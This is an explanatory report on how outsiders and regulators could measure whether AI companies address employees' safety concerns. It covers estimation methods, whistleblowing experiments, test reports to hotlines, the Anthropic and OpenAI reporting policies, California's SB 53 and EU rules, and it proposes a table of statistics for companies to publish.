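A regulator could create a fairer comparison by randomly choosing which companies must open all their past concerns to inspection. Inspectors would then find addressed concerns as well as failed ones, so they could estimate both chances of publicity in the odds formula. But with only five or six companies, the result would depend heavily on which ones were chosen. Dyck and colleagues had 2,757 companies, and one of their measures still left only 21 frauds to analyse.

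### Estimating occurrence and detection separately

Some researchers model how often something happens with one equation and how often anyone finds it with another. The economist Jonathan Feinstein was among the first to set out such models, in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). His earlier paper *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) takes a similar approach, using over a thousand inspections to study the violations inspectors found while allowing for those they missed.

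Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the idea to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985. His first equation estimates how much income a taxpayer hides, given facts such as their income and whether they own a business or a farm. The second estimates how much of this the examiner finds, and allows some examiners to be better than others. The average examiner found about half of the hidden income. Differences between examiners were large and explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did.

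It is hard to tell whether few detected cases reflect rare events or poor detection. If an examiner finds evasion in 20% of tax returns, perhaps 20% of taxpayers evade and she catches them all, or perhaps 40% do and she catches half. To separate these possibilities, researchers need a factor that affects detection but not evasion. The choice of examiner can be such a factor if the tax agency does not assign particular kinds of taxpayers to its best examiners.

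Suppose one examiner finds evasion in 40% of returns and a colleague with similar returns finds it in 20%. The first is probably twice as good at detecting evasion, but we can't tell from this how much they both miss. To estimate that, researchers have to make a further assumption, for example that the best examiner misses nothing, or that the unobserved influences follow a particular statistical distribution. Feinstein assumes a normal distribution. He warns that the two equations can't always be separated, and that readers should treat his absolute detection rates with caution.

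Applied to AI companies, the first equation would estimate how often concerns fail and the second how often failures become public. Researchers would need a variable that makes a failure more likely to reach the press without changing how the company treats the concern. The number of reporters covering the company may not meet this condition, because managers who expect press attention may treat their staff more carefully. Feinstein's tax model also assumes that examiners never find evasion where there was none. The equivalent assumption would be that every public allegation of retaliation is true, which is unsafe given the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

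The method might work better inside a company. An independent body could assign closed concerns at random to several reviewers and compare how many failures each found. This would require at least a few hundred concerns and an assumption about how many failures even the best reviewer misses.

### Experiments on who speaks up

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden cases because the researchers create the wrongdoing themselves and can see how everyone reacts. In their review, Fischer and Gollwitzer compare studies that describe a hypothetical situation with studies that stage a real one.

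In a 2012 study by Bocchiaro and colleagues, an experimenter told students that a trial on sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations. He then asked them to recommend the study to fellow students as exciting, without mentioning these effects. Participants could complain to an ethics committee by leaving a form in a mailbox in the laboratory. Only 9% of the 149 did so. When the same researchers gave people a hypothetical scenario, 65% said they would report.

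Other staged wrongdoing has produced a higher reporting rate. In a 1991 experiment by Miceli, Dozier and Near, the experimenter asked students to give answers that would fit his hypothesis, and 32% of the 295 participants reported this. Reporting was easier in this experiment because a questionnaire asked participants directly whether anyone had asked them to do something objectionable. This suggests that an AI company might hear more concerns by asking every employee than by waiting for reports, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

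Researchers also use games played for money. In one, a participant playing a manager can break the rules to enrich the firm at the public's expense, and participants playing employees can report this at a cost to themselves. Fischer and Gollwitzer compare two games, in which 33% and 38% of participants reported. They note that nobody has yet tried all these methods on the same people to see whether the results agree.

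None of these methods measures how a real company responds, so they cannot show what share of concerns a company addresses. In a hypothetical scenario no company responds, and in a staged one the researchers decide in advance what happens after a report. A student who puts a form in a mailbox does not wait months for an answer or risk a career. Experiments can help to show what makes people more willing to speak, and they are a good reason to distrust AI employees' predictions about whether they would speak up.

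A company could run a more realistic experiment on its own staff by giving half its teams, chosen at random, a named person to take concerns to. At the median reporting rate among NAVEX's clients, a company with 2,000 employees would expect about 16 or 17 reports a year from each half. Even if the named contact increased reports by 50%, to about 25, the gap would be small enough to arise by chance. The company would need to run the experiment for several years, or together with other companies.

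### Test reports

Researchers can also test a reporting channel by sending a report through it. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent nearly 250 large American companies four anonymous inquiries each, about possible bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. He found that a fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, and that about 10% did not respond promptly.

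Some of these obstacles would not appear in a company's written policy. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, describes an "anonymous" email hotline that accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told the caller he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

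A quick reply doesn't prove that the company handled the matter well. One inquiry concerned a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and who might later influence planning decisions that affected the company. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer without asking for more information. About half said yes and half said no, so at least some probably answered too hastily.

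Legal and ethical limits also kept the tests mild. Harvard's lawyers worried that a false report could cause a company to waste money on an investigation, so Soltes asked about what might happen instead of alleging that something had happened. He sent no further information if a company asked for it and waited only two weeks for a reply. The tests could therefore check whether companies received and answered messages, but not whether they would investigate properly.

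A company's hotline could do perfectly in a test of how it handles calls even if the company fails to investigate the allegations it receives. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager said nobody had investigated them adequately before 2014. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft, which cost ADT more than $100,000. He thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if someone had looked into the first call.

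AI companies can run such tests more easily than outsiders, and Anthropic has committed to testing its hotline. A monthly test could show whether a message arrives, how soon somebody answers, and whether the sender stays anonymous. Twelve successes in twelve tests would be encouraging, but that result would not be very surprising even if the channel lost about a fifth of messages.

Test reports reveal much less about how a company handles concerns that are hard to act on. A company loses almost nothing by answering a test politely, but a real warning that a new model is unsafe might delay a release or embarrass a senior executive, and the person who sends it risks their career. To make the test harder, a board could secretly plant a harmless flaw in a safety evaluation and ask an employee to report it. That would show whether investigators find a real problem, though managers would still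 have little reason to punish anyone. If such tests became common, investigators might also start to dismiss strange but genuine reports as tests.

### What a handful of companies could use

Suppose five AI companies each receive six grave concerns a year, 30 in total. If outsiders know that the companies addressed 14 and failed to address 10, the share addressed is between 47% and 67%, depending on what happened to the other six. Test reports are also practical now, as long as nobody mistakes a quick reply for a proper investigation.

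Capture–recapture is unlikely to work for grave concerns at a single company, because the estimate might depend on one or two matches. It is more promising when concerns of every kind are pooled across several companies or years. A study like the one on Andersen's clients, or a model with separate equations for failure and publicity, would need far more companies or concerns than the AI industry now has.

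Because there are only 30 grave concerns, investigating each one would be better than estimating how they ended. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists intensive data collection on a small part of a population as one of three ways to measure how often people break rules. An independent reviewer could read the file on each concern, interview the employee who raised it and the manager who decided on it, and judge whether the company had addressed the concern. At three working days per concern, this would take one person less than five months.

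For less serious concerns, the reviewer could draw a random sample. If the company failed to address five of 20 concerns drawn from a log of 60, the failure rate for the whole log would probably be between about 12% and 45%. This estimate is imprecise, but how a concern ended doesn't affect its chance of being in the sample, as it does with press reports.

The reviewer would still miss employees who told nobody and concerns that nobody wrote down. A confidential survey could reach some of these people. The reviewer would also need permission to speak to former employees, including any who signed a settlement, because the company's files may be least reliable for employees who have left.

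## What AI companies and regulators record and publish

An independent reviewer can read only what a company has written down. AI companies keep records of some concerns, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest companies to share certain reports with their directors. But as of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published how many concerns its employees raised or what the outcomes were.

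### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. A separate policy explains how employees can report possible violations of those rules. The February 2026 version of this reporting policy, which Anthropic published in March, lets employees raise a suspected violation informally or file a formal report.

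AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's formal reporting route as of December 2025. Employees could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, which also produces the benchmark figures for other industries. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they were about him. The officer presumably knows the rules better than almost anyone, but he has to judge whether the company has followed rules he is responsible for.

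Under the February version, Anthropic tests the hotline periodically and updates its board every quarter on all reports, whether or not the investigation substantiated them. The board's count is therefore a sound denominator for formal reports about the RSP. Telling the public is optional, so Anthropic could still announce only the reports that led to improvements.

The board's count is complete only for formal reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees raise 40 worries about the RSP in a year, 36 of them in conversation and four through the hotline. The board hears of four. The next year employees again raise 40 worries, but managers have started telling them to put worries in writing, and the board hears of 12. Reports have tripled although nothing has become more dangerous. The number could also fall because managers persuade people to settle worries in conversation, and the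 board couldn't tell this from a real improvement.

The count would exclude many safety concerns because they do not allege a breach of the RSP. Anthropic lists three channels for its staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for RSP violations. An engineer who thinks a test is too easy, even though it meets every written rule, would probably use the forum.

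What counts as a breach also changes with the rules. Anthropic introduced version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. If a new version drops a requirement, employees can no longer report the company for ignoring it, so the number of reports may fall because the company has promised less. Anyone comparing reports from two years would need to know which version applied in each.

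### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", which it defines as good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Employees can raise these concerns without alleging that anyone broke a rule. Examples include unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing, and new capabilities that create new risks.

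Under the policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, update the employee within 30 days. For complaints such as retaliation or harassment, it may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI counted these deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but they don't apply to AI safety concerns. For those, OpenAI promises only that the compliance team will follow up and tell the employee when the review is over.

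The review of a safety concern, which is also not a formal investigation, checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The compliance team may conclude that they are, or take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. This is a reasonable way to handle disagreements about judgement, but OpenAI could close every safety concern on time without anyone deciding whether the employee was right, so a high closure rate would be weak evidence of safety.

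Employees may find it hard to know which category applies. The policy lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a colleague skipped a required test may not know whether it was deliberate, yet that determines which deadlines apply and where the report appears in any statistics.

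Misconduct also includes leaking to the media and using unapproved communication channels, which were both involved in the dismissals of October 2026. A total count of misconduct reports would therefore include both reports made by worried employees and reports made about them.

OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, because resolving them often requires a lot of context. It asks them to escalate any that discussion fails to address. This is probably good for safety, since a colleague who understands the model can act faster than a compliance officer. But the log of escalated concerns will leave out every concern that ended with the first discussion, whether colleagues settled it or the employee gave up.

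AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about performance indicators, monitoring of the system, or regular reports to the board, employees or the public on how the system is used. The policy also doesn't describe how to appeal. OpenAI may do some of this without mentioning it in a document written for employees.

### No published totals

OpenAI (2026) says in its short announcement introducing the policy that its anonymous Integrity Line opened in April 2024, but doesn't say how many people have used it. After nearly three years, the company must have at least a rough count.

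Anthropic may have come closer to publishing a count of internal reports. AIWI reports that the company informally gave some information about use of its reporting channel in a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with METR, but doesn't say what the information was. AIWI also says Anthropic was the first leading AI company to publicly commit to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. Monitoring could easily produce annual totals, but Anthropic has not committed to releasing them.

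Anthropic's Risk Reports would be an obvious place for such figures, since they appear every three to six months and already assess the company's safeguards. The contents list of the February *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how outside users can report problems, but none on reports from employees. The review of the August report revealed a contested risk rating, but readers can't tell from one disagreement how many others there were.

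AIWI rates six companies on the transparency of their whistleblowing systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six pass the lowest level, which requires little more than saying that a policy exists. Only OpenAI passes the second level, which requires a public policy. None passes the third, which requires evidence about outcomes and how well the system works. AIWI's table marks Anthropic's policy as not public, although AIWI welcomed its publication in December 2025. The table may be out of date, or AIWI may not give credit for a policy that covers only the RSP.

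Other raters score companies' safety frameworks on "speak-up culture". They give credit for a stated mechanism, such as a channel for raising concerns, and not for results. Two companies that described the same anonymous hotline would get the same score, even if one received 40 concerns and addressed 35 while the other received two and ignored both. Raters can hardly do better while companies publish no results, and a company without any mechanism probably deserves a low score. But a high score isn't evidence that employees speak up.

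AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. AIWI's campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies is a milder request, but it has met resistance. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

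### California's new duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Anthropic says it has a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it.

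According to the text on FindLaw, a large developer must give "covered employees" an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. It must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. AIWI noted that OpenAI doesn't promise the monthly or quarterly updates in its January policy, though the company may provide them anyway.

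Together, these duties produce much of the data needed for useful statistics. Monthly updates create a dated record of what the company did, and directors receive reports that ended badly as well as those that ended well. However, this part of the law does not require the company to publish a total.

The public figures will instead come from the state's Attorney General, who must report annually from 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The state's official list, in its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026. The first report, due within weeks, goes to the governor and the legislature and must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed.

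This leaves out any concern that an employee raised only inside the company, which is probably most of them. It also leaves out several other groups:

- "Covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI says it is unclear whether that means a small safety team or a large share of the staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who was eligible.
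- Contractors generally fall outside the law, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- Other employees who report a violation of SB 53 have protection under California's general whistleblower law, but the Attorney General's report doesn't have to include them.
- A danger that breaks no law counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
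- An employee who goes to a federal agency may not appear either. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority under the law.

To see how much this could exclude, suppose that staff and contractors at the companies covered by the law raise 200 safety concerns in a year. Of these, 140 involve neither a violation of the act nor a large enough danger. Another 20 come from contractors or employees who aren't covered. Of the remaining 40, employees raise 35 only internally and take five to the Attorney General, who has reviewed four by the time of the annual report. The report would cover four of the 200 concerns, or 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the official figure could easily be low even when many concerns are unresolved.

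LawAI points out that employees may use the law's internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe it. Someone with a sincere hunch about an unfinished model may therefore be able to report it without being sure of protection. Employees who know this will tend to report clearer cases.

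Outsiders won't be able to fill the gaps by requesting the individual reports, because covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the act. The exemption protects people who might otherwise be easy to identify, but it makes the annual report more important.

The law doesn't say whether the Attorney General's report must give the number of reports, their subjects or their outcomes, so a lot will depend on what the Attorney General chooses to include. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, confidentiality or public safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If the first report gives only a vague summary, other governments may do the same.

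### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Transformer reports that the EU also launched a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in late 2025.

The directive requires member states to send the European Commission annual figures on reports to their authorities, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, if those figures are available centrally. The figures leave out concerns raised only inside a company, whether it settled or ignored them. An AI concern that did reach an authority might not be identifiable in a national total that also includes reports about tax and food safety.

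European rules may even strengthen visibility bias. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, the law may protect employees who go public if they first reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, if the danger is imminent, or if they could expect that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Employees whose company dealt with the problem have no such protection for talking about it publicly. These limits are sensible, but they mean that European cases will tend to become public after something has gone wrong.

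US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending in early November 2026. If Congress passed it, employees outside California might be more willing to report concerns or answer a survey. But protection from retaliation doesn't by itself produce statistics, so Congress would have to require those separately.

### A minimum table of statistics

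A company could publish most of what outsiders need in a table of seven items. AIWI's examples of useful indicators include several of these items, such as reports received, appeals and the share of employees reporting concerns who later left.

| Statistic | What the company would count | Error it helps correct |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and informal concerns, by severity | Concerns raised with anyone who has the authority to act, split into grave and other | Having no denominator, or one that includes only formal reports |
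| Time to answer | Share of concerns that received a reply with reasons within 30 and 90 days | Leaving unanswered concerns out of the average |
| Outcome | Addressed, failed, withdrawn or still open | Visibility bias |
| Action taken | Changes to a model, test, rule or release date | Mistaking a polite reply for a solution |
| Appeals | Requests for a second review, and how many changed the decision | Relying on the first reviewer's judgement |
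| Employment | Share of reporters still employed after 12 and 24 months, compared with similar colleagues | Missing delayed retaliation and people who have left |
| Staff trust | Share who say in an anonymous survey that they would use the channel | Mistaking silence for a lack of problems |

Informal concerns are the hardest to count. No company can log every doubt that employees express in conversation, and trying to would make people talk less. A workable rule would be for managers to write one line whenever an employee asks for a safety decision to be changed or reviewed. The company could then check the total against an annual survey that asks all employees whether they made such a request. If managers recorded 30 requests and the survey suggests there were 90, the company should publish both numbers.

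"Grave" needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the concern turns out to be right. It could cover any concern that, if correct, would justify delaying a training run or a release, and any alleged breach of the law or the company's safety policy. Someone outside the affected team should decide whether a concern is grave when it arrives. Otherwise, a company could lower its count of grave failures by deciding afterwards that the concerns it ignored had been minor.

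The table uses the share of concerns answered by a deadline because an average response time can mislead by leaving out concerns that are still open. If a company has answered six concerns in ten days each and left four open for 200 days, its average response time is ten days, but it answered only 60% of the concerns within 30 days.

Outcomes and actions need separate rows because a company can address a concern by giving good reasons for changing nothing. Appeals offer a limited check on those reasons. If 20 employees appeal and a board committee changes 10 decisions, the first reviewers are probably too quick to dismiss concerns. If the committee changes none, the first reviewers may be excellent, or the committee may rarely disagree with management.

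The employment figures need a comparison group because people in the AI industry change jobs often. Suppose 14 of 40 employees who raised concerns left within two years, while 20% of similar colleagues left over the same period. At that rate, about eight of the 40 would have left. Chance alone would produce 14 or more departures only about once in 50 times, so the gap would deserve an explanation. It would not prove retaliation, since people who think their employer is reckless have a good reason to resign. The company should therefore also report how many resigned, were dismissed or left under a settlement.

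A company can't follow anonymous reporters in this way because it doesn't know who they are, so the survey of current and former staff would have to ask about them. The survey could also measure trust. If 90% of employees know about the channel but only 30% would use it, the company has a problem that won't appear in its log.

### Objections to publishing

Publishing small counts of concerns can reveal who raised them. If a company reports that it received one grave concern this year and failed to address it, many of its employees will know who raised it.

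Multi-year totals reduce this risk. A company with about three grave concerns a year could publish one total of nine or so every three years. The periods should not overlap. If it published totals for 2026–2028 and then 2027–2029, anyone who knew the figure for 2026 could use them to work out the figure for 2029. But three years is a long time in this industry, and a channel could break down completely before anyone outside found out. Several companies could therefore publish a combined figure every year, and each could publish its own total every third year. Their boards would see the exact numbers every quarter.

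A more serious worry is that companies will try to improve their statistics without handling concerns any better. A manager who wants fewer recorded failures can mark a dismissed concern as answered, persuade the employee to withdraw it, or call it a suggestion. One who wants to show an active speak-up culture can encourage many trivial reports. Publishing several statistics together makes this harder, because manipulating one will often affect another. For example, pressuring employees to withdraw concerns should raise the number withdrawn and lower staff trust.

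Outside audits would catch more. Suppose a company closes 60 concerns and wrongly marks ten of them as addressed. An auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen files has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only three were wrongly marked, the chance is still about 71%. The auditor would also need to speak to the employees.

SB 53 doesn't provide for this. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Companies could add the task to reviews they have already agreed to. Anthropic's RSP provides for external review of its Risk Reports, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. But an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish what employees say could confirm the totals but be unable to explain what was wrong with them.

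Companies may also object that their investigations are legally privileged, meaning that they can keep confidential what they and their lawyers tell each other to seek or give legal advice. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't promise not to claim privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. If OpenAI did claim it, an employee who sued for retaliation could have trouble finding out what the company said about her concern.

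In US law, attorney-client privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so a company can say that it received 12 concerns and answered nine without revealing any legal advice. Letting an auditor read the files is harder, because sharing a lawyer's advice with an outsider can end its protection. The compliance team could keep a factual record, separate from the lawyers' notes, of each concern's date and severity, the reply and any action taken. If lawyers ran an investigation from the start and the auditor couldn't see enough to judge it, the company should publish the number of such cases so that readers know how much of its data has not been independently checked.
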